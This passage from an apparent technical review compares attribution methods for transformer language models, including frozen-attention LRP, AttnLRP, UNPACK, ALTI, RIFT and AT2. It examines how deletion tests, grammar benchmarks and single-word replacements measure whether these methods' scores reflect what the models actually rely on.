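| Attention scores of a, b, c | Attention weights | Relevance of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.69 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.17 |
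| 1, 1, 1.69 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.38, −0.13, −0.42 |
| −1, −1, −0.31 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | −0.38, 0.13, 0.08 |

The head does the same thing in all three rows, and deleting c would raise the logit by 1 in each. Yet c's relevance is negative in two rows and positive in the third. Such a shift could happen in a real model if the tokens' vectors shared a component that raised or lowered all their scores equally.

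The relevance in each row also adds up to −0.17, not the 0.5 that went into step 2. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias in the softmax, which returns equal weights even when all the scores are zero. This is reasonable, but AttnLRP then loses part of the adding-up property that motivated the frozen version.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found another problem with splitting products in half. If a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, the shares depend on the order of the steps. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives shares of 6, 6 and 12, whereas multiplying 3 by 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three numbers to zero would lower the output by 24. They also built two small image classifiers that compute the same function but group the multiplications in attention differently. AttnLRP's scores for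 the two had a correlation of only 0.79. (These classifiers had no softmax, which prevents this kind of regrouping in ordinary attention.)

You et al. then compared both versions of LRP with the measured effect of removing each token from BERT's input. They masked each token so that no position could attend to it and the other attention weights adjusted. This is the same operation as deleting c, so the measured effects include steering. The frozen version predicted these effects better on sentences from film reviews, with an average correlation of 0.52 against 0.22 for AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP is the version that gives credit for steering. On full-length reviews, the two were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

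It seems that crediting steering with a poor rule can be worse than ignoring steering. When You et al. applied the frozen rule to only some layers, most of the improvement came from the middle and later ones. They blame the softmax step, which relies on the effect of tiny changes in the attention scores, whereas removing a token is a large change. These results cover only BERT, and a correlation of 0.52 is not high. AttnLRP also beat ALTI-Logit on Llama 3 models in the benchmark by Arras et al., so this evidence is not enough to dismiss AttnLRP.

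### Keys, queries and values in equal parts

UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, handles attention in a third way. It holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the original run, which turns the model into a linear graph, and then passes credit backward through that graph. Unlike other methods that freeze the attention weights, it also passes credit to the keys and queries that produced them.

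UNPACK first divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, according to how much each weighted value added in the relevant direction. It then splits each position's credit equally among whatever produced the value at that position, whatever produced the key there, and whatever produced the query at the attending position.

In the lookup example, the token "M" gets 9 and "K" gets −1, as before. A third of the total lead, about 2.7, now goes to the query, and part of that goes to the second "river". Some of the key's third goes to the first "river". This is a clear improvement on zero, but the query's share is set by convention, not by anything in the run. Replacing the second "river" with "hill" would change the lead by 16.

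Token c still gets zero because its value adds nothing, which leaves no credit to pass on to its key. Chen and colleagues consider this a strength because it keeps attention sinks from dominating the scores. When they divided credit by attention weight alone, the start marker ranked first on 32% of "gave a drink to" prompts. Under their actual rule, it never ranked first. This is an improvement when a sink makes no difference to the output, but the rule treats a sink that does make a difference the same way.

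The same prompts contain a well-studied case of steering. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Alice". Earlier researchers had shown by patching that some heads detect the repeated name and change the queries of the heads that copy names, steering those copying heads away from "Bob". The second "Bob" should therefore count against the answer "Bob", or at least support it less than an unrepeated name supports itself as the answer.

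Chen and colleagues measured how far this suppression offsets the credit a name normally gets for predicting itself. A value of 0 means no suppression, and 1 means the token gets no more credit than an unrelated name in the same position. The results were 0.67 for LRP with frozen attention, 0.89 for AttnLRP and 1.09 for UNPACK. The measure was undefined for information flow routes because their scores are the same whichever name one asks about.

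The frozen version presumably registers some suppression because it holds fixed the weights that the steering produced. The copying heads already attend less to "Bob", so "Bob" gets less credit. But the frozen version can't attribute the reduction to the token that caused it. Chen and colleagues warn that there is no correct value to compare these results with, and that a higher number doesn't make a method better. They also state that UNPACK measures contribution to the actual run, not the effect of an intervention.

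### Which effect the user wants

In the three-token example, zeroing c's value doesn't change the logit, and deleting c raises it by 1. The first result is a direct effect, with the attention weights held fixed, and the second is a total effect. Both sides accept these results. Supporters of frozen attention think a score should describe how the model put together its output, while their critics want it to include why the model attended where it did. To that extent, they disagree about which effect a score should measure.

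Whether to hold attention fixed depends on the purpose, as does the choice between production and dependence. An editor checking which passage a chatbot copied a figure from can use scores that hold attention fixed, but a score of zero for "river" could badly mislead someone rewording the prompt.

Some of the disagreement is factual, though. Researchers can measure how far the two effects differ in a real model on ordinary text by removing a token once with the attention weights free to adjust and once with the other tokens' weights held at their original values. They can also check whether AttnLRP's halves or UNPACK's thirds match either effect. For "river", neither method matches either effect. For c, UNPACK's zero matches the direct effect, while AttnLRP's score changes with a shift in the attention scores that alters neither effect. If a heat map is captioned as showing which words the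 answer depended on, a score of zero for "river" is wrong.

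## What deletion tests and human annotations show

Researchers usually test attribution scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and seeing how the model's output changes. They can do this whatever the attribution method holds fixed when it computes the scores. They also compare the scores with the words that should matter according to human annotators or the rules of grammar.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

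Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. Two common measures come from a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept.

Suppose that BERT gives "negative" a probability of 0.97 for the Yelp review. Removing the ten highest-scoring words lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.57. Keeping only those ten words lowers it to 0.95, so sufficiency is 0.02. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

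For ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues combined the results for several cut-offs, where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x:

```
comprehensiveness = 1/6 x sum over k of [ f(x) - f(x without the top k%) ]
sufficiency       = 1/6 x sum over k of [ f(x) - f(only the top k%) ]

k = 0, 5, 10, 20, 50
```

Removing 0% of the words changes nothing, so only four of the terms can add to comprehensiveness. If the code follows the printed formula, the highest possible score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

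Researchers still use both measures for language models, but compute them differently. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes or keeps the top 10% to 50% of tokens, in steps of 10 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of drops in probability, so a drop from 0.97 to 0.67 does not count, and high sufficiency is good. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

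Even within one paper, a comparison of attribution methods may be unfair because the test can remove more information for some methods than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out this problem and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

### ALTI's results

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Three of their datasets were about sentiment: SST-2 (short sentences), IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). The fourth contained Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked, and the model had to decide whether it should be singular or plural. These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT:

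| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |

ALTI scored 0.308 on IMDB, which by the printed formula means that the probability fell by an average of 0.46 over the four removals, compared with 0.32 for integrated gradients and 0.14 for rollout. Sufficiency on IMDB ranked the three methods in the same order, with scores of 0.031, 0.060 and 0.185.

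ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It also had the lowest sufficiency in all of them, with one tie. Its lead was large on long reviews and sometimes slight on single sentences. With DistilBERT on verb agreement, for example, it scored 0.382 against 0.372 for integrated gradients. (The paper gives two figures for ALTI with BERT on Yelp, 0.255 and 0.221, but either is about twice the score of the best alternative.)

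In a separate comparison, Ferrando and colleagues isolated the effect of using distance instead of vector length by computing both with Euclidean norms and combining the layers by rollout. On IMDB with BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.148 for lengths and 0.286 for distances. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance then added only 0.022. In RoBERTa, the two changes added similar amounts, 0.070 and 0.063. Distance-based scores can be wrong when vectors cancel, but they ranked words better than lengths did on these texts.

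Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether ALTI gives similar results for similar models. On SST-2, they fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. For every pair of models, they measured how much the top 25% of tokens overlapped and how strongly the full rankings correlated. ALTI's rankings agreed more closely than those of the gradient-based methods.

One study compared word rankings across ten models, on the assumption that models which behave identically should get identical explanations. Consistency is a weak test of accuracy, since a method that ranked words by length would produce the same ranking for all ten models. Models that reach the same verdicts may also rely on different words, in which case their rankings should differ.

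Ferrando and colleagues didn't compare ALTI with methods that themselves remove words, such as masking one word at a time. They cite earlier research which found that deletion tests favour such methods. ALTI beat gradients and other context-mixing methods, but these experiments don't show how it compares with directly measuring the effects of removing words.

### From a good ranking to an effect

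A deletion test intervenes on the input, so it can link ALTI's scores to the model's prediction, which ALTI's formula does not do. On IMDB, the words that ALTI ranked highest mattered more to BERT's confidence, as a group and on average, than those that integrated gradients ranked highest. This is good evidence that ALTI's rankings predict the effects of deletion for this model and this kind of text.

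The deletion tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order in which the scores rank the words. If three words score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, changing the scores to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 would leave both results unchanged. A good result therefore doesn't show that a word with a score of 0.3 has three times the effect of a word with a score of 0.1.

The deletion test also doesn't check words one by one. Suppose a review contains two complaints, either of which is enough for the verdict "negative", as in the OR case. A method that ranks both complaints at the top does very well on the test, because removing both changes the verdict and keeping only those two preserves it. But removing either one alone has no effect, so a reader who took the high scores as individual effects would be wrong about both.

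*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a stricter test called single deletion, which removes one feature and compares the change in output with that feature's score. In a correct explanation, the two should be proportional, and a feature with no effect should score zero. ALTI's results provide little evidence about whether it would pass this test.

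Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, treated feature importance as a search for the set of words that scores best on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. They tested every method with the same amount of compute on six text-classification datasets. Popular methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, did not consistently beat random search. Only their own search method did, by up to 17 points of comprehensiveness over the next best method. They didn't test ALTI, which has the advantage of needing only one run. But for someone who only wants to know which deletions matter most, and has enough compute for many runs, searching for them directly seems better.

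### Inputs the model has never seen

The best-known objection to deletion tests is that they feed the model strange text. Removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). ALTI's tests deleted much more, since measuring sufficiency at 5% means deleting 95% of a review. If BERT's confidence then drops, the deleted words may have been important, or BERT may handle fragments poorly.

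Replacing words with BERT's mask token doesn't solve the problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that models like BERT are usually pretrained with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, whereas a deletion test may mask up to 100%. They add that a model is likely to forget what the mask token means during fine-tuning, when the token no longer appears in its input.

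Hase and colleagues think this objection, as people usually put it, is confused. For a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. The question of what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar is about a different model. This seems right, and it means a deletion effect is a real causal effect even when the text is odd.

Their own objection concerns how people interpret the effect, since readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then measures importance by replacing the word with a mask. Every score depends on BERT's output for a lone mask, an input that never appeared in training. That output comes largely from the starting weights and other choices unrelated to sentiment, so the measured effect is real but partly accidental.

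An early remedy was to retrain the model on texts without the top-ranked words and see how much accuracy it lost. Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of compute, can leak the correct labels through the pattern of deletions, and tests a different model from the one being explained.

#### Training with masks

The alternative is to train the model on texts with missing words before running the test. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They then used a statistical test to check whether the masked texts were still unusual for the model. Across 16 datasets, methods that mask words to compute their scores generally scored higher on faithfulness than gradient-based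 ones.

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs extended this approach to pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model that learns to generate text by restoring masked tokens. Because its training covers every masking rate, the mask comes to mean "no information at this position". The researchers define a token's score as how much the output's logit falls when a mask replaces that token.

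A faithful score must meet two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered input the score refers to. Agreement requires that the score predicts the measured change within a stated tolerance. Training with masks ensures validity, but a method can still fail agreement by making bad predictions about familiar inputs.

The paper computes the scores with integrated gradients, moving from the mask's vector to the word's vector in small steps. If only one token moves at a time, the steps add up to the effect of masking that token, apart from a small numerical error. In the usual version, all tokens move together, and only the total for the whole text has to match the effect of masking all of them. Only the two ends of the path are states that the model was trained on, although the paper describes the whole path that way. The points in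 between are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in training.

This reply also works only for models trained with it in mind. It can't show how much unfamiliar inputs affected ALTI's 2022 results.

#### Averaging over replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, proposed a method in May 2026 that needs no special training and leaves no gap in the text. They put every token in the vocabulary into the position in turn and average the results:

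```
score = log [ P(response | prompt) / D ]

D = sum over all tokens t of
      P(response | prompt with t in this position)
      x P(t | the rest of the prompt)
```

The last factor gives more weight to tokens that fit the words on both sides. Language models normally predict only from left to right, but Bayes' rule turns those predictions into the probability of a token given the words before and after it. The model's own probabilities therefore determine which replacements count as natural.

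The drawback is that the score depends on how predictable the word was. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If the context makes the two words equally likely, D is 0.35 and the score is 0.54. If the context favours the original word by nine to one, D is 0.55 and the score is only 0.09. Swapping the words has the same effect on the response in both cases.

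Drawing replacements that fit the context can be criticized, as Shapley values can, for confusing observing a word with setting it. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) also discusses this objection. Ignoring the context would bring back unnatural text. Training with masks involves a similar compromise, because a model that is good at filling gaps will often guess the missing word. Both methods in effect measure what a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies, which is reasonable to measure but is different from the effect of changing the word to something else.

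The method also requires a lot of computation. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and fully scoring one token of a prompt takes about that many runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest considering only the most likely replacements in future. They tested the method on eight small models and seven prompts. On six of the models, it usually matched or beat five other methods on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two further measures, but seven prompts are too few to establish much. They also say that the score describes the distribution of texts, not the model's decision process.

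### Grammar as the answer key

People can also find a heat map convincing because it looks right. Ferrando and colleagues note that ALTI highlights phrases such as "don't plan on returning" in negative reviews, as one would expect. In their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues call agreement with human judgement "plausibility" and distinguish it from faithfulness.

Some researchers nevertheless use human highlights to grade attribution methods. *Double Trouble* (2021) argues that if a classifier predicts people's labels well, its explanations should highlight the words that people consider decisive. But a classifier can reach the same labels in a different way. The comparison is also difficult in practice because people mark only the words that support a label, so *Double Trouble* first sets all negative scores to zero.

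Grammar offers a less subjective standard. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb is plural because "officers" is. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 such sentences from Wikipedia. In each, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as "skater" does. The researchers used a parser to find the subject, then used each method to explain the model's preference for one verb form over the other. They kept only the sentences where the model preferred the correct form.

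Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a sentence if it ranks the subject first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. These are the averages, with frozen attention for LRP:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
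| Gradient | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit into contributions, is the best method on GPT-2. AttnLRP, which also gives credit to the attention weights, is the best on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal. In their example heat maps, ALTI-Logit gives a lot of importance to Llama's start-of-text marker, which may partly explain it, because the subject can score at most 1/2 when the marker ranks first. Whatever the cause, a method's success on one family of models is a poor guide to its success on another.

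The benchmark also corrects an earlier one. In their 2023 paper on ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and colleagues took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the rain stops, the farmers", the next verb must agree with "farmers", but their answer key would have listed "rain". ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in that paper and 0.81 on the new benchmark. That difference is larger than ALTI-Logit's lead over AttnLRP on the same model. The mistake may also have affected the finding that ALTI-Logit does especially well on verbs far from their subjects. It doesn't affect ALTI's 2022 results, because deletion tests don't need an answer key.

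Even flawless subject labels describe English, not the model. The parser that found the subjects would score a perfect 1 on this benchmark for any model, including one with random weights. A high score is evidence about influence only if the model relies on the subject.

A model might not rely on the word that the benchmark expects. In the sentence about the officers, "love" is also plural, so a model could predict "smile" by copying the number of the earlier verb. An accurate attribution method would then highlight "love" and score lower on the benchmark. A model could even predict the plural whatever the sentence, which is correct for 67% of the sentences.

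The design does rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to match the verb to the nearest noun. A model that did this would often choose the wrong verb, yet GPT-2 small is right 92% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 95%. These models therefore probably rely on the subject, or on something closely tied to it, in most sentences. Changing "officers" to "officer" and checking whether the preferred verb changes would test this for a particular sentence. The benchmark leaves out the sentences that the models got wrong, which could be just as informative. In those sentences, the model may well have followed a noun like "skater", and a faithful method should identify that noun even though it isn't the subject.

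Importance scores on words other than the subject are also hard to interpret. On GPT-2 small, only 34% of ALTI-Logit's positive scores went to the subject. We can't tell from grammar whether the other 66% is error or reflects words that GPT-2 really used. When Arras and colleagues checked whether the subject had a positive score and every other word had a zero or negative one, no method did noticeably better than chance on Llama. They concluded that the assumption behind this measure was wrong, rather than all the methods.

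They suggest that future work use synthetic tasks, which give researchers more control over what a model learns. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues had already planted artificial cues in real datasets and checked whether attribution methods could find them. A planted cue is a better standard for judging attributions than grammar, provided that the model's predictions show it has learned to use the cue. Bastings and colleagues found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

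## How well attribution scores predict measured effects

Deletion tests remove words in groups. A more direct check is to change one word at a time and see whether words with higher scores have larger effects. Jin and colleagues note that researchers have rarely run this check on attention-based scores in decoder-only models.

### Replacing words one at a time

Jin and colleagues ran the check on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Of their 576 prompts, 448 were synthetic lookups similar to the earlier "river: M" example, with the records mixed into filler prose or placed next to it. Some of these prompts needed two lookups in a row, and others gave two conflicting letters for the same key and asked for the first. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, such as "What type of animal did onlookers claim was piloting the boat?"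 The answer, "monkey", appears once in the paragraph.

They measured effects as follows:

1. Choose 12 words from the prompt, some relevant to the answer and some not.
2. Replace one of them with a random word of the same kind, run the model, and record how much its preference for the original answer changes.
3. Do this again with a different random replacement, and average the sizes of the two changes.
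4. Repeat for all 12 words, then calculate the rank correlation between these effects and the attribution scores.

The measured effects are noisy. Replacing the same words in two different ways gave rankings that correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so even an excellent attribution score would have a correlation with them well below 1.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from the same weighted routes as attention rollout, but treats the weights as electrical conductances instead of multiplying them along each route and adding up the results. A link with weight c has a resistance of 1/c, the resistances along a route add up, and a word's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance route. A single weak link therefore gives the whole route a high resistance, since a weight of 0.01 adds a resistance of 100.

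The two methods can rank words in opposite orders. In this made-up example with two layers, word A has one fairly strong route to the answer, and word B has ten weak ones:

| Word | Routes | Weights along each route | Rollout score | RIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.06 | 1 / (1.7 + 10) = 0.086 |
| B | 10 | 0.3, 0.03 | 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 | 1 / (3.3 + 33.3) = 0.027 |

Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with rollout, attention flow and a score that just measures how close a word is to the end of the prompt. These are the average rank correlations with the measured effects:

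| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two lookups in a row | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Closeness does well on two lookups only because those prompts put the relevant records right before the question. The researchers also divided the prompts into nine datasets, each with one model and one style of prompt. RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the datasets, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37 in any of them. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77% to 96% as well as a second replacement of the same word did.

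How the researchers arrived at RIFT makes the result more convincing. They had expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over every route, to be the best score. In a first round of experiments, it was nearly unrelated to the effects, so they switched to single routes. They then fixed the code and the criterion for success before measuring any effects on new prompts, and RIFT won all 27 planned comparisons.

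However, much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant record. On the synthetic prompts, a rule that marks only the words of that record would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining words, whose effects are small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. It did better on Wikipedia text, where it beat the corresponding rule and reached 0.42 to 0.44 among the remaining words.

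The 12 words also all came from the records, passages or filler, not the question. In "river: M, hill: K, river:", the final "river" is the question, and it determines which letter the model returns. The experiment therefore can't show whether RIFT gives enough credit to a question word that steers attention.

These correlations are with the size of an effect, not its direction. When Jin and colleagues kept the sign, which shows whether a replacement helped or hurt the answer, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, though it was still higher than every baseline's. The drop is unsurprising because RIFT's scores, like rollout's, have no sign.

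### Why adding up routes favours early words

Rollout and attention flow did badly mainly because they tracked the position of a word. In a decoder, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. A route from a word to the answer can therefore stay where it is or move towards the answer at each layer, but can never go back. The further a word is from the answer, the more ways there are to divide the journey among the layers:

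```
number of routes = C(d + L - 1, L - 1)

d = distance from the word to the answer position
L = number of layers
C(n, k) = number of ways to choose k things out of n

3 layers:    d = 1 gives 3     d = 2 gives 6     d = 10 gives 66
28 layers:   d = 1 gives 28    d = 100 gives about 3 x 10^27
```

Jin and colleagues prove that if every link has the same weight, a word's rollout score is proportional to its number of routes, its attention flow is proportional to d + 1, and its RIFT score doesn't depend on distance. Real attention weights are far from equal, but the number of routes still has a strong influence. Across the nine datasets, rollout's correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.54 and −0.91, so it generally ranked early words higher.

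Attention flow is an even clearer case, because it ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. All flow to the answer passes through the last layer's attention weights, and a word can use only the weights on its own position and later ones, so its flow can't exceed their total. Each position further back adds another positive weight to that total, so the limit rises towards the start of the prompt. In one of the models, the flow equalled this limit exactly, so the ranking gave the order of the words and no information about which ones matter.

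This contrasts sharply with Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 results, in which rollout's scores for a small six-layer model correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words. They had warned that both their methods would probably favour early tokens in decoders, and suggested a correction. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions, so a corrected rollout might do better.

The reason a single route predicts effects so well is less clear. Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels through a few strong routes, which would fit earlier findings that a small number of attention heads do most of the copying. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the word containing the answer was a single jump to the answer position. In the Qwen3 lookups, 87% of these jumps occurred at one layer, such as layer 20 of 28. Jin and colleagues haven't intervened on that layer to check whether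 the model reads the answer there.

They also remark that if attention were fixed, a word's influence would equal rollout's sum over routes, though this would be true only if the layers passed on plain averages. Routes can cancel in a real model, so thousands of weak ones may add up to much less than rollout calculates. This could be another reason leaving them out helps.

RIFT and rollout use identical weights, so the gap between them comes entirely from how they combine the layers. Changing the weights mattered much less in these tests, although researchers have put a lot of effort into improving each layer's scores since 2020. When Jin and colleagues replaced the attention weights with ones based on the lengths of the value vectors, RIFT's correlations on Wikipedia text fell from 0.68 to 0.57 and from 0.67 to 0.65. On the synthetic prompts they stayed about the same.

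### Not all heads are equally informative

RIFT and rollout both average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer. This discards information, because some heads attend to the words the model is using and others don't. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked, "How many yards was Neil Rackers' shortest field goal?" One head attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of Rackers' three field goals, while two others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. When the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

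Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

1. Take 2,000 training texts and the model's response to each.
2. Hide each token of the source text with a probability of one half, and measure how likely the model still is to give the same response. Do this 32 times per text.
3. Find one coefficient per head such that the attention weights, multiplied by these coefficients and added up, best predict the measured probabilities.

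The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a single run.

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They removed random sets of words or sentences and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining ones predicted how likely the model was to give its original response. This test is stricter than comprehensiveness because the scores have to predict the effects of arbitrary removals, not just removal of the top words. AT2 did about as well as methods that run at least 32 removals per new text, and it consistently beat gradients and averaged attention. Averaged attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier research had found it quite accurate for some other models.

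AT2's coefficients also worked on tasks that weren't in the training data. Attention weights therefore contain information about causal effects, but the researchers had to measure thousands of effects to learn which heads to rely on. The word "causal" is easier to justify for AT2's scores than for rollout's, because AT2 fits its scores to the results of interventions.

Even so, AT2's scores predict average effects over many partly hidden texts. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer, as in the OR case. The model can always answer when the first sentence is present, but only half of the time when it is hidden, because the second is present half of the time. The best additive score for each sentence is therefore 0.5. Removing both sentences lowers the output by 1, as the scores predict, but removing either one alone lowers it by 0 instead of 0.5. No pair of fixed additive scores can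 predict all three effects correctly.

A very different model shows how wrong an individual head can be about individual inputs. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small two-layer transformer on a problem from number theory. The model sorts elliptic curves, which are a type of equation, into two classes based on a sequence of 128 numbers, and it is right about 99% of the time. Konda then took pairs of curves from different classes and pasted the internal vector at one position from the first curve's run into the second's. The effect is the fraction of the gap between the two curves' outputs that this restores:

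| Position in the sequence | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but gets almost no attention, while position 11 gets the most attention and isn't among the ten most influential positions. Attention favours the prime-numbered positions, and seven of the ten most influential ones are prime, so Konda concludes that attention gives the right general picture but not the right details.

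The mismatch may arise because a small weight multiplies a long value vector, or because one of the other three heads in that layer attends to position 31. The effect also depends on how much the numbers at a position differ between the two curves, which an attention weight doesn't measure. A score that included the value vectors might have picked out position 31, but Konda tested only raw attention. The largest effect is 3.4% of the gap, so no single position matters much in this model.

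### Several cues for one answer

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) compares a context-mixing score with an intervention on deliberately redundant input. The model has to predict the last pronoun in texts from Wikipedia biographies, each of which contains two to six cues to the person's gender. For example, one text introduces Ron Masak as an American actor, and its next sentence starts with "He" and ends by mentioning "his" work in the theatre. The model has to predict "his", and the cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He".

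They first used Value Zeroing to find which cues contributed most to the representation at the pronoun's position. This method sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the direction of a layer's output changes. The first cue contributed most in BERT, and the last cue contributed most in GPT-2. Raw attention weights and attention rollout showed no consistent pattern on the same texts.

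Amirzadeh and colleagues then pointed out that Value Zeroing shows how information gets into the representation but "does not show whether this information is actually used during inference". To test whether it is used, they rewrote each text with the opposite gender ("Amy Willinsky is an American actress..."), ran the model on the rewritten text, and stored the value vectors. They pasted these vectors into the original run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results generally agreed with Value Zeroing. The first cue mattered most in BERT, and the later cues mattered most in GPT-2.

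The one exception was in texts with just two cues, the person's first name and surname, where GPT-2's prediction depended more on the first name. Amirzadeh and colleagues report no such exception for Value Zeroing. Their explanation is that a surname usually doesn't indicate gender, so it does little to help GPT-2's prediction unless the model has memorised who the person is. If so, this is a real example of the "nachos" problem, in which a word contributes to a representation but has little effect on the prediction.

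The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation for individual words. Amirzadeh and colleagues compared averages for the first cue, the second cue and so on, which doesn't show whether Value Zeroing ranks the words of a particular text correctly. Both measurements also leave the attention weights unchanged. Amirzadeh and colleagues chose this because replacing a whole word would also change the attention pattern. But if a cue works by redirecting attention, the two methods will agree because both miss its effect.

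Changing one cue had an effect even though the others still gave the right answer, whereas in the OR case removing one input does nothing. This is partly because the researchers measured a probability, which can fall a little without changing the predicted word. They also replaced the cue's value with one that pointed to the opposite gender, so the model received conflicting evidence, not just less evidence. Deleting "actor" might have had much less effect, since "Ron" and "He" would have remained.

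### The choice of intervention

These experiments changed words or vectors in different ways, and the type of change can affect which attribution method looks best. Jin and colleagues repeated their synthetic tests using gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in a word's vector, instead of replacements. RIFT still led on most datasets, but for two of the instruction-tuned models, rollout matched or beat it on some. A researcher who had measured only gradients could have judged rollout much more favourably.

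Gradients also don't reliably predict the effects of replacements. On the synthetic prompts, gradient times input correlated with the replacement effects at only 0.18 to 0.33, even though it used the model's answer and RIFT didn't.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain why such estimates go wrong. They studied attribution patching, a popular shortcut for activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow when there are thousands of them. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the intended change instead, and so assumes that the output changes along a straight line. Suppose the output is a² and someone changes a from 1 to 3:

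```
true change:          9 - 1 = 8
gradient estimate:    slope at 1 x change in a = 2 x 2 = 4
curvature term:       1/2 x 2 x 2^2 = 4
corrected estimate:   4 + 4 = 8
```

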